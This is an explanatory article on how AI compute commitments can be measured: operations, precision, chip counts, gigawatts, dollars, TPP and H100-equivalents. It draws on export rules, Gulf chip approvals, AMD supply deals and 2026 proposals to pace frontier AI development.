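# Units for AI compute commitments: how agreements define and measure training compute

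## What a compute commitment measures

A compute commitment is a promise or rule that caps, reserves or divides the computing power ("compute") used for artificial intelligence. States or companies may make one with each other, or a single company may bind itself. Suppose a company agrees to hold no more than 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and runs that many at 40% of their top speed. The limit on chips stays the same, but the total number of calculations they perform grows with time, reaching 2.6 × 10^25 after 95 days and almost four times that after a year. If negotiators were worried about very large training runs, a limit on chips would slow such a run down without capping its size.

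### Operations, speed and precision

Part of the trouble is that "compute" is ambiguous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, distinguishes two common senses: the hardware that AI runs on, and the amount of calculation chips do for a task such as training a model.

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. When a language model processes a token (a word or a piece of one), the chip represents the token as numbers, multiplies these by the parameters of a layer, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. Each multiplication or addition is one operation. Most use floating-point numbers, a computer's version of scientific notation, and are called floating-point operations, or FLOP. As a rule of thumb, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model that uses all of its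 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token.

Training takes more computation per token than running a model. The forward calculation, which produces the model's prediction, takes about two operations per parameter. In training, the chip then compares that prediction with the token that came next and works back through the layers to find how far each parameter should move. This takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six per token. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 operations.

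Inference, the running of a finished model, needs only the forward calculation. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but by the arithmetic above, total inference compute overtakes training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on. A hundred million people using 10,000 tokens a day each would reach that point in a month. For widely used systems, inference can eventually exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The same chips can do both training and inference, and reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores, itself involves a lot of inference. A commitment about training therefore needs a rule for telling the two apart, while a commitment about chips covers both, whether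 or not its drafters intended that.

An operation is a unit of work, and operations per second, written FLOP/s, is a speed. They are related roughly as the distance a car has travelled is to its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an A100, which can carry out 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that rate for a week, it carries out 1.9 × 10^20 operations, and multiplying by the number of chips gives the total for the run.

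That speed holds for 16-bit numbers. Precision, the number of bits that hold each number, affects speed because shorter numbers need less memory and circuitry, so a chip can process more of them per second. The H100, Nvidia's successor to the A100, peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and about twice that at 8 bits. Developers use shorter numbers where the model still performs well despite the extra rounding. A ceiling on operations per second therefore means little unless the precision is specified. A ceiling on total operations has a milder form of the same problem, since an 8-bit operation normally counts the same as a 16-bit one.

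### The identity behind every unit

Chips are a stock. Operations are a flow, which mounts up for as long as the stock is at work. One identity links them:

operations done = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the useful computation chips perform as a fraction of their theoretical maximum. It falls short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because parts fail. The week-long example from Heim and Koessler omits utilisation for simplicity. At 40% utilisation, the A100 would perform about 7.5 × 10^19 operations in the week.

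The identity also turns partial information about a training run into an estimate. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, according to an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Over 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds, those chips could have carried out 6.4 × 10^25 operations at peak. Utilisation is uncertain, and the estimate is 1.9 × 10^25 operations at 30% utilisation and 3.2 × 10^25 at 50%.

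A training run can use fewer chips if it lasts longer. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, told Transformer that a run of 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, 200,000 H100s would finish that run in 146 days, and 400,000 would finish it in 73 days. A cap on operations treats the two runs as equal, although only a very rich company could attempt the faster one. A cap of 200,000 chips rules out the faster run but allows the slower one, even though both produce the same model.

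Each unit that an agreement might use pins down some terms of the identity and leaves the others to whoever made the promise.

| Unit | What it fixes | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number of chips | Speed of each chip, time, utilisation |
| Gigawatts or dollars | An outer bound on the hardware | Operations per watt or per dollar, time, utilisation |
| Peak performance, including H100-equivalents | Number of chips × peak speed | Time, utilisation |
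| Chip-hours | Number of chips × time | Speed of each chip, utilisation |
| Operations | The whole product | The mix of chips, speed and time; the quality of the algorithms |
| Effective compute | The product × a factor for better algorithms | The mix of hardware and algorithms; whatever the factor misses |
| Share of a total | The ratio of two quantities | The size of the total |

A party under pressure will look for growth in the factors that its commitment doesn't limit, and it can do this without acting in bad faith. A company with a cap of 25,000 chips can stay within the cap while tripling its peak speed by replacing its A100s with H100s, then doubling it again by moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

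Counting operations closes those routes, but better algorithms can still get the same capability from fewer operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that puts this gain for language models at the equivalent of doubling the training budget every nine months. At that rate, after three years a fixed cap would permit capabilities that once took sixteen times as many operations. Recent disclosures suggest the effect is large in practice. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to company figures in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

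### Caps, allocations and triggers

Commitments also differ in what happens when a party reaches the specified amount of compute. A cap is a limit that the party may not exceed. For example, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, would require states to prohibit training runs above a set number of operations.

An allocation reserves a share of compute for a purpose or a party. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports Anthropic's calculation that it used 6% of its AI research and development compute for safety work in one week of July 2026. That figure measures past use, whereas a promise never to let the share fall below 6% would be an allocation.

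A trigger is a level at which duties begin. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The developer may continue, but must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The 25,000 A100s in the opening example would exceed that threshold on their 38th day.

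A single document can set thresholds in two units. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is an amount of compute, and for computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, which is a speed. A cluster exactly at the speed threshold, running at full speed, would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. A cluster a tenth as fast would need about four months, and its owner would have had to report the model but not the cluster.

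Some kinds of agreement need more precise compute measurements than others. Heim and Koessler concede that there is no standard method for measuring training compute, but they think the exact details are not critical because the compute used in large runs was growing about fourfold a year. This is persuasive for agreements in which crossing a compute threshold triggers a developer's duties. At that growth rate, a 30% error in the count shifts the start of those duties by about ten weeks, and a careful developer can take on most of them early. Heim and Koessler see compute thresholds as a first filter, to be followed by closer study of the model to determine what safeguards it needs.

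The argument does not apply to caps. Under a cap, a 30% measurement error changes the amount the parties agreed on by 30% every year, and a rival who suspects such an error has a reason to leave the agreement. Much of the literature on compute thresholds is about triggers, so its reassurances about measurement may not apply to caps.

### What exists in late 2026

Triggers are already law in the EU and in California, where SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The United States also restricts exports of AI chips based on their peak performance. Caps on training are still only proposals, some of them detailed, but in 2026 the heads of the companies that such caps would bind began publicly asking for a slower pace.

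More than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies had by then signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace", or deliberately slow, automated AI development. Fist and Khan observed in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the word still needed a definition. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made it more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company; coordination among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress"; and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He stated explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training.

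Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call the same day, but they may not have been endorsing the same idea. Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow and spoke of companies withholding new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would limit what companies release without limiting the compute they use.

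The law firm Holland & Knight lists the amount of training compute as one of three things companies could agree to limit under Amodei's plan, along with the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. It also warns that American courts may treat such an agreement between competitors as an illegal restriction of output, so a cap agreed among companies would probably need government backing.

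Amodei compared a possible "speed limit" on AI self-improvement with the SALT missile treaties, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). The 1972 SALT agreement counted missile launchers, and both superpowers went on to fit more warheads to each missile. A treaty that counts chips would similarly leave the parties free to use faster ones.

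The closest thing to a joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI), which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It has four layers: internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, a company team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accounts by Infosecurity Magazine, in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, which quotes the text at length, and in Business Standard's *US AI accord* mention no number of chips or operations and no share of compute. Based on those reports, the accord is a commitment about oversight, not compute. It is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed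 up its terms as an invitation to press ahead and self-police.

The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards, so they could still adopt a common measure. Altman has suggested perplexity, rather than compute, as a candidate for those talks. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers track it. He wants a first common limit based on perplexity or a similar metric, and a statement of what developers must achieve before they pass it.

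Anthropic has so far measured its own restraint in calendar time. It delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, and it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date for pretraining.

Neither alternative is obviously better than counting operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) points out that pretraining loss, from which perplexity is calculated, doesn't account for reinforcement learning. According to figures IT之家 reproduces from the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a capabilities index, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Perplexity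 is also hard to compare between developers who split text into tokens differently.

A staff member of the evaluation group METR, speaking for himself, nevertheless thought it much better than "just compute" for pacing, because so much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Such efficiency gains are a serious objection to any limit set as a fixed number of operations. But compute still has two practical advantages, which Heim and Koessler stress. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it without learning how the model works. Perhaps for that reason, limits on inputs such as compute are still the most representative form of pacing under discussion, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

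## Chips, gigawatts and dollars

Most existing promises about computing power come from commerce and export control. They count the chips, electrical capacity and money that buyers and sellers handle every day. These measure how much hardware a party has or can pay for.

### What counts as one chip

A nominal chip count is the number of physical chips a party holds, regardless of their speed. It requires a definition of "chip", and current hardware allows several.

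In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs (Nvidia's term for its AI chips) outside China. He gave a figure of 4 million for Hopper, the previous generation, which includes the H100. Epoch AI points out that he was counting dies, the separate pieces of silicon inside a chip package. Each Blackwell package contains two dies and each Hopper package contains one, so Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell packages, fewer than the 4 million for Hopper.

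Nvidia's customers mostly install Blackwells in racks. The most common rack, the NVL72, holds 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs). A buyer could truthfully record it as one system, 36 "superchips" (a CPU with its two GPUs), 72 GPUs, 108 processors or 144 dies. A cap of 10,000 "units" could therefore allow 5,000 GPUs if a unit is a die, or 720,000 if it is a system. One sentence in the agreement can settle this, for instance by counting packages and excluding CPUs, although manufacturers would then have a reason to put more dies in each package.

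Differences between generations are harder to remove by definition. A GB200 (a Blackwell GPU as installed in such a rack) has 2.53 times the peak speed of an H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Nvidia made the H20, a heavily downgraded Hopper, for the Chinese market. Epoch AI estimates that it sold for about $12,000 in 2024, against $28,000 for an H100 or H200. In a nominal count, each of these chips counts as one. Nobody would hold an H20 under a cap, because it would take the place of a faster chip. If a supplier owed someone a number of chips under an allocation, it would be tempted to deliver only H20s.

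### The Gulf approvals

On 19 November 2025 the United States approved chip purchases by two state-backed Gulf companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows each of them "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", subject to security and reporting requirements. The GB300 is an updated GB200 with more memory.

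The statement sets a maximum and ties it to a named chip, so neither company can enlarge its quota by waiting for a faster generation. But it contains no rule for converting other chips into GB300s, and news outlets interpreted it differently. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) described chips with computing power equivalent to 35,000 GB300 processors, while Stratfor's *U.S. Approves Sale of Advanced AI Chips to Saudi, Emirati Tech Companies* (2025) referred to GB300 "servers or equivalents". If a server is a 72-GPU rack, each company could buy 2.5 million GPUs. That cannot be the intended meaning, because Nvidia had shipped only about 3 million Blackwells outside China by then. Reading "GB300" as the superchip with two GPUs is more plausible and would double the quota to 70,000 GPUs. The licences may well settle this. The public statement also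 leaves open whether the companies may replace chips that wear out, and whether chips they rent abroad count towards the quota.

Microsoft's licences for the same country are measured in A100s, a much older chip. Microsoft reported that it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, made up of A100s, H100s and H200s, and permission to ship GB300s equivalent to another 60,400. A GB300 has about eight times the peak 16-bit speed of an A100, so if that was the conversion, the second figure means roughly 7,500 GB300s. G42's approval for 35,000 would then be more than four times as large, despite the smaller number.

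The two countries have also used a third unit, the gigawatt. In May 2025, US and Emirati representatives signed an agreement to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus in the UAE, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward*. At about 2,200 watts each, including supporting equipment, 35,000 GB300s need 78 megawatts, less than 2% of the campus's planned power.

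### What a gigawatt includes

Data centres need electricity for every chip they run, so electrical capacity puts a ceiling on the number of chips that can work at once. How high the ceiling is depends on which equipment the figure covers. A chip has a power rating of its own. The server around it adds memory, CPUs and fans. "IT power" covers all the computing equipment in the building, including network switches, and total site power adds cooling and electrical losses. Engineers call the ratio of site power to IT power the power usage effectiveness, or PUE, and Epoch AI uses a range of 1.1 to 1.7 for it. With Epoch's figures for the GB200, one gigawatt covers the following numbers of GPUs:

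| What the gigawatt includes | Watts per GPU | GPUs per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 1,200 | 833,000 |
| Servers | 1,833 | 546,000 |
| All IT equipment | 2,090 | 478,000 |
| Whole site, PUE of 1.1 | 2,299 | 435,000 |
| Whole site, PUE of 1.7 | 3,553 | 281,000 |

The largest number is three times the smallest, so a company that wants to look big will quote site power, and one under a cap will prefer to count only the chips.

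A second ambiguity is whether a figure refers to rated or drawn power. Rated power is the most that the equipment can draw, and it stays the same whether the chips are busy or idle. SpaceX, for example, reports a "nameplate" capacity of 1.0 gigawatt for its AI data centres. Drawn power is what a meter shows at a given moment. A limit on rated power restricts how much hardware an owner can install. Under a limit on drawn power, an owner could install more chips than the limit allows to run together, and use them in turns. Neither limits the total work done over a year, which would require an agreement to count energy, in gigawatt-hours.

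Company announcements rarely make these distinctions, so outsiders have to guess. OpenAI disclosed that it had about 1.9 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts a 90% probability on this being IT power, partly because the industry usually quotes IT power and the other reading gives a surprisingly small fleet. It then divides the power among Nvidia's chip models according to what Nvidia was selling at the time, which gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same peak speed), with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. As a check, it made a separate estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing and got 1.64 million. These two estimates are close, but for the end of 2024 the same methods gave 384,000 and 506,000. OpenAI is also easier to estimate than other companies, because it published its power figures and used almost entirely Nvidia chips.

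### Why a gigawatt holds more computation over time

Newer chips draw more power than older ones, but their speed has grown faster than their power draw. The next table compares the chips by peak speed, using IT power per GPU from the same documentation.

| Chip | Watts of IT power per GPU | GPUs per gigawatt | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 926 | 1,080,000 | 340,000 |
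| H100 | 1,453 | 688,000 | 688,000 |
| GB200 | 2,090 | 478,000 | 1,210,000 |
| GB300 | 2,216 | 451,000 | 1,140,000 |

A gigawatt can power less than half as many GB200s as A100s, but the GB200s' combined speed is 3.6 times as high. The GB300, which has about 100 gigabytes more memory than the GB200, provides slightly less speed per gigawatt.

A power limit loosens over time, though more slowly than a limit on the number of chips. A company that replaces all its H100s with GB200s multiplies its peak speed by 2.53 if its number of chips is fixed, and by 1.76 if its IT power is fixed. This is a reason to limit watts rather than chips for anyone worried about upgrades.

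### Deals written in gigawatts

In October 2025 AMD (2025), Nvidia's main American competitor in AI chips, announced that OpenAI would deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several generations. Deployment of the first gigawatt, using MI450 GPUs, was to start in the second half of 2026. OpenAI made a binding commitment to buy only that first gigawatt, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator. As an incentive to buy the other five, OpenAI received a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. It gains the right to these shares in stages as its purchases approach 6 gigawatts, provided that AMD's share price also reaches certain targets, the last of which is $600.

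AMD made a very similar deal with Meta in February 2026, for "up to" 6 gigawatts (AMD, 2026), beginning with a custom version of the MI450. Again only the first gigawatt is binding. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026) describes it as a "gigawatt equivalent of certain AMD Instinct GPU products", so a gigawatt here is a quantity of hardware. Meta earns its first shares when AMD ships the first gigawatt, and OpenAI when AMD delivers it, so the GPUs count in full even before they are installed or powered on.

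AMD has not disclosed how many GPUs make up a gigawatt in its deal with OpenAI. It redacted the schedule for OpenAI's shares, and it did not attach to the filing the supply agreement that defines terms the warrant leaves undefined. If AMD's machines resemble Nvidia's, the number of GPUs per gigawatt could vary by a factor of up to three, depending on what the gigawatt includes.

These contracts fix the rough scale of the hardware and the first chip model to be delivered, but leave open the number of chips, their speed, and most of the later purchases. On a call with investors, AMD (2026) described the Meta deal as six gigawatts over five years. If efficiency keeps improving, the sixth gigawatt will provide considerably more computing power than the first. This suits buyers, who want as much computation as they can get from the electricity they have secured. In a treaty that capped each side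 at six gigawatts, it would be a loophole, because each side could add computing power under the cap by installing more efficient chips.

Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*, from October 2025, describes its agreement with Google in all three crude units: up to one million TPUs (Google's own AI chips), tens of billions of dollars, and "well over a gigawatt" of capacity coming online in 2026. The million is a maximum and the gigawatt is a forecast, and Anthropic hasn't publicly promised to reach either. The announcement doesn't break the million down by generation, but it does mention the newest, Ironwood, whose peak speed is similar to a GB200's. A million Ironwood chips would equal roughly 2.5 million H100s, while Epoch AI estimates that one gigawatt of the mixture of TPUs Google owned at the end of 2025 would equal about 1 million H100s. The two figures may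 be compatible, because "well over a gigawatt" has no upper limit and covers only one year's deliveries, but an outsider trying to hold Anthropic to this announcement wouldn't know which to use.

### Money

Dollars are the least precise of the three units. OODA Loop's *Anthropic, Google sign on Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Deal* cites industry estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion, including $35 billion for chips. Fortune's *Meta signs AI chips deal that could go up to 100 billion* (2026) values Meta's six gigawatts from AMD at no more than $100 billion, or about $17 billion per gigawatt. Differences in suppliers' prices and in the equipment counted probably explain much of the gap. Still, converting a spending limit into an amount of hardware could produce an error of a factor of two, even before accounting for the hardware's performance.

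A fixed budget for chip purchases buys more computing power each year. By Epoch AI's price estimates, a billion dollars bought about 33,000 H100s in 2023 and about 27,000 GB200s in 2025. Those GB200s have the combined peak speed of 68,000 H100s.

Renting, by contrast, cost the same per unit of peak speed for the H100 and the newer GB200 in August 2025. An H100 cost $1.30 an hour and a GB200 $3.30, according to SemiAnalysis surveys cited by Epoch AI. A company with a capped rental budget would have gained no peak speed by switching to the GB200. Its cap would have allowed more compute only as rental prices fell across the market, as they had been doing since 2023.

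Rental prices can also rise. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. If these are Blackwells, as Epoch presumes, the price is around $4.50 an hour for the equivalent of one H100, more than three times the previous year's survey price of $1.30. The contracts may differ in length and in what they include, so this is weak evidence of a general trend. But a billion dollars a year rents the equivalent of 88,000 H100s at $1.30 and 25,000 at $4.50, so a price rise of that size would reduce the compute allowed under an unchanged spending cap by more than two thirds.

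A dollar limit also treats companies unequally. Cloud partners own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a cap on chip purchases would barely constrain either company directly. A cap on cloud bills would miss most of the compute Google uses. Google's costs are also lower. Epoch suggests that Google's TPUs cost it less than half of what others pay to rent Nvidia chips.

Even the relative size of two companies depends on the unit. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about three quarters as much electrical capacity as OpenAI, but it spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. The capacity figure comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI is not a neutral source on a rival. Cheaper chips and late growth in Anthropic's capacity could also account for some of the difference. If the two companies had wanted to freeze their relative positions, they would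 first have had to agree on a unit and on the figures.

### Whether crude units are good enough

These units are practical because they can be checked without revealing what the chips are computing. Inspectors can count chips, and sellers keep invoices. A large data centre needs a grid connection and cooling equipment that is visible from above, and Epoch relied partly on satellite images to determine when sections of SpaceX's Colossus 2 site began operating. The AMD contracts also show that sophisticated parties with opposed interests will risk a lot of money on such a count. At the final price target of $600, each warrant would be worth $96 billion, and how much of it the customer receives depends partly on gigawatts purchased. The parties can do this because they have private definitions to rely on, and a public agreement would need definitions too.

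The main objection, raised earlier against a cap of 25,000 A100s, is that a company can switch to faster chips and still comply. It could even sell the old chips to someone outside the agreement. Custom chips make this problem worse. AMD is adapting Meta's GPU to the models Meta runs, which can increase the useful work from each gigawatt even if neither the number of chips nor their official speed goes up.

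For an agreement lasting a year or so, this matters little, because replacing a whole fleet takes time and the parties could agree on a lower number at renewal. Over five years, it could undo most of a cap. The parties could write annual reductions into the text, but they would have to predict how fast chip designs will improve. They can avoid this by naming a reference chip, as the Commerce Department did. A quota of 35,000 GB300s can represent the same amount of compute in 2030 as in 2025 if the licence specifies what makes another chip equivalent to a GB300.

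## Peak performance: TPP and H100-equivalents

The Gulf quota of 35,000 GB300s equals about 88,000 H100s by peak speed at 8 bits, and about 133,000 by Total Processing Performance (TPP), the US government's measure of peak performance. Both figures come from public specifications. They differ because TPP reflects the GB300's unusually high speed at 4 bits.

### How to calculate TPP

TPP comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The Bureau (BIS) is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, and TPP lets it apply one threshold to chips that work at different precisions. The formula is:

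TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. By industry convention it counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. The bit length is that of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip's score varies with bit length, its highest score counts.

An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which is 495 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. Datasheet figures usually include the doubling, so a reader can multiply 990 by 16. Doubling the 990 again is an easy mistake and gives 31,680.

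At 8 bits the H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 15,832 (1,979 × 8). This differs from the 16-bit result only by rounding, because halving the length of the numbers doubles this chip's speed. A company therefore can't get around a TPP cap by moving its work from 16 to 8 bits, as it could with a cap on operations per second.

TPP also adds up easily. Eight H100s have a TPP of 126,720, and 10,000 have 158.4 million.

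### Dense and sparse ratings

Nvidia's recent chips can skip some multiplications by zero. If a developer prunes a model so that two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero, the chip skips them and can finish in half the time. Nvidia advertises this higher speed as a "sparse" rating. TPP uses the "dense" rating, which assumes that the chip carries out every multiplication, as it does in most training.

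Confusing sparse and dense ratings usually causes a twofold error, which is hard to spot from the numbers alone. The H100's sparse rating at 16 bits is 1,979 trillion operations per second, the same as its dense rating at 8 bits. Someone who finds that number unlabeled in a table could multiply it by either 8 or 16 and get a TPP of 15,832 or 31,664.

Good analysis can contain this mistake too. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* puts the dense 8-bit performance of the B200, a Blackwell GPU, at roughly 10 petaflops (10,000 trillion operations per second). That is about its sparse rating; the dense rating is around 5 petaflops, in line with Epoch AI's figure of 2.53 H100s for a GB200. The article estimates that a country would need two billion car microcontrollers to match 100,000 B200s. Using the dense rating lowers that to about one billion, which hardly weakens the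 argument. Under a cap, however, the same mistake would halve or double how many chips a party could own.

Halving a chip's sparse rating doesn't always give its dense rating. For Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the B300, Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists 20 petaflops sparse and 15 dense at 4 bits. It also lists an unlabeled 10 petaflops at 8 bits, which is the sparse rating. A reader who took that figure as dense would think the chip's dense speed at 4 bits is 1.5 times its speed at 8 bits, when it is three times as fast.

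### The several values of an H100-equivalent

For many chips, the number of H100-equivalents doesn't depend on the precision. A GB200 reaches 2.5 petaflops at 16 bits and 5 petaflops at 8 bits, and equals 2.53 H100s at either precision. It reaches 10 petaflops at 4 bits, so its TPP is 40,000 at all three precisions.

The B300, the GPU in a GB300, does not follow this pattern. Nvidia left its 16-bit and 8-bit speeds unchanged and raised its dense 4-bit speed to 15 petaflops. The H100 has no 4-bit hardware for comparison. The following values use dense ratings for the B300 as installed in GB300 racks.

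| What is divided | H100 | B300 | B300 in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 990 | 2,500 | 2.5 |
| 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| TPP, highest score | 15,840 | 60,000 | 3.8 |
| Fastest speed at any precision (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 15,000 | 7.6 |

Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's, and ChinaTalk notes that most studies compare chips at 8 bits. MIRI's draft treaty defines an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, "or" a TPP of 15,840. These two definitions agree for an H100 but give different counts for a B300. The draft places controls on any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, so someone could hold six B300s below the limit by 16-bit speed, but only four by TPP. The draft's instruction to add up the TPP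 of each chip favours the TPP definition, but its formula doesn't specify which precision to use when a chip's TPP differs between precisions. The American rule, which uses the highest score, would resolve that ambiguity.

Other designers are moving in the same direction as Nvidia. OpenAI's inference chip, Jalapeño, reaches up to 3.4 petaflops at 8 bits and 13.4 at 4 bits, according to Tom's Hardware. It therefore equals 1.7 H100s by 8-bit speed and 3.4 by TPP. Under an 8-bit convention, the extra 4-bit speed doesn't count toward a company's cap.

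How much this matters depends on which workloads companies can run at 4 bits. Inference already works well at that precision, but it is less clear whether training does. Tom's Hardware doubts that Jalapeño's 4-bit format is good enough for training, while ChinaTalk reports that developers are training newer models at 4 bits. If 4-bit training becomes normal, an 8-bit convention will badly undercount the newest chips. TPP will undercount them less, but it still gives a 4-bit operation half the weight of an 8-bit one. A B300 at 4 bits performs 7.6 times as many operations per second as an H100 at 8 bits, but TPP counts it as only 3.8 H100s.

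### Converting China's exaflops

Governments publish totals that have the same problem. China's national figure for computing power was about 2,180 exaflops in June 2026, and its target for 2030 is 9,800. An exaflop here is a million trillion operations per second. Converting the figures into H100s requires the precision behind them:

| Assumed precision (dense) | 2,180 exaflops, in H100s | 9,800 exaflops, in H100s |
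|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2.2 million | 9.9 million |
| 8 bits | 1.1 million | 5.0 million |

If the total adds up sparse 16-bit ratings, the answer is again 1.1 million. An H100's ordinary arithmetic units reach about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so if the total used those ratings, the answer would be more than 32 million, which is implausible.

Outside estimates only partly resolve this. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk put China's compute at 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, more than a third of it accessed remotely. That leaves less than 1.9 million inside the country, which falls between the two rows of the table. Some of those chips may have been smuggled in and be missing from official statistics.

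The target is 4.5 times the current figure at any precision, as long as both figures use the same one. If officials switched from 16-bit to 8-bit ratings, the 2,180 exaflops would become 4,360 with no new chips, assuming China's chips double their speed at 8 bits as the H100 does. A treaty that capped China's exaflops, or promised it a certain number, would need to specify the precision.

### American limits written in TPP

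The United States has written limits on AI chips in TPP for several years, and three recent rules use it in different ways.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion rule, would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any destination and rationed them by country. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares it to the Allied Powers' rationing system in the First World War. Close allies would have had almost unrestricted access, and arms-embargoed countries such as China would have had none. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the UAE, would each have received a countrywide allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, which is about 50,000 H100s or 13,000 B300s. A company from one of these countries that met strict security conditions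 could have obtained more than six times its country's ordinary allocation.

Because the allocation was in TPP, a country that chose faster chips would have used up its allocation with fewer of them, which avoids the main weakness of a chip count. No country tested this. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. By then, American policy had become much more generous to some of the countries concerned. The 35,000 GB300s approved for G42 have a combined TPP of 2.1 billion, 2.7 times what the Diffusion rule had allocated to the entire UAE. In July 2026 the Commerce Department went further and approved the Emirati government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's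 *News and Updates* (2026).

The January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), applies to individual chips. It allows case-by-case review of licences to sell advanced chips to China if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bureau previously presumed that it would deny these licences. The two examples named in the rule are Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of 15,840 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, and AMD's MI325X, with about 20,900 and 6,000. The limits appear to have been chosen to include those two chips, while the B200 exceeds both limits.

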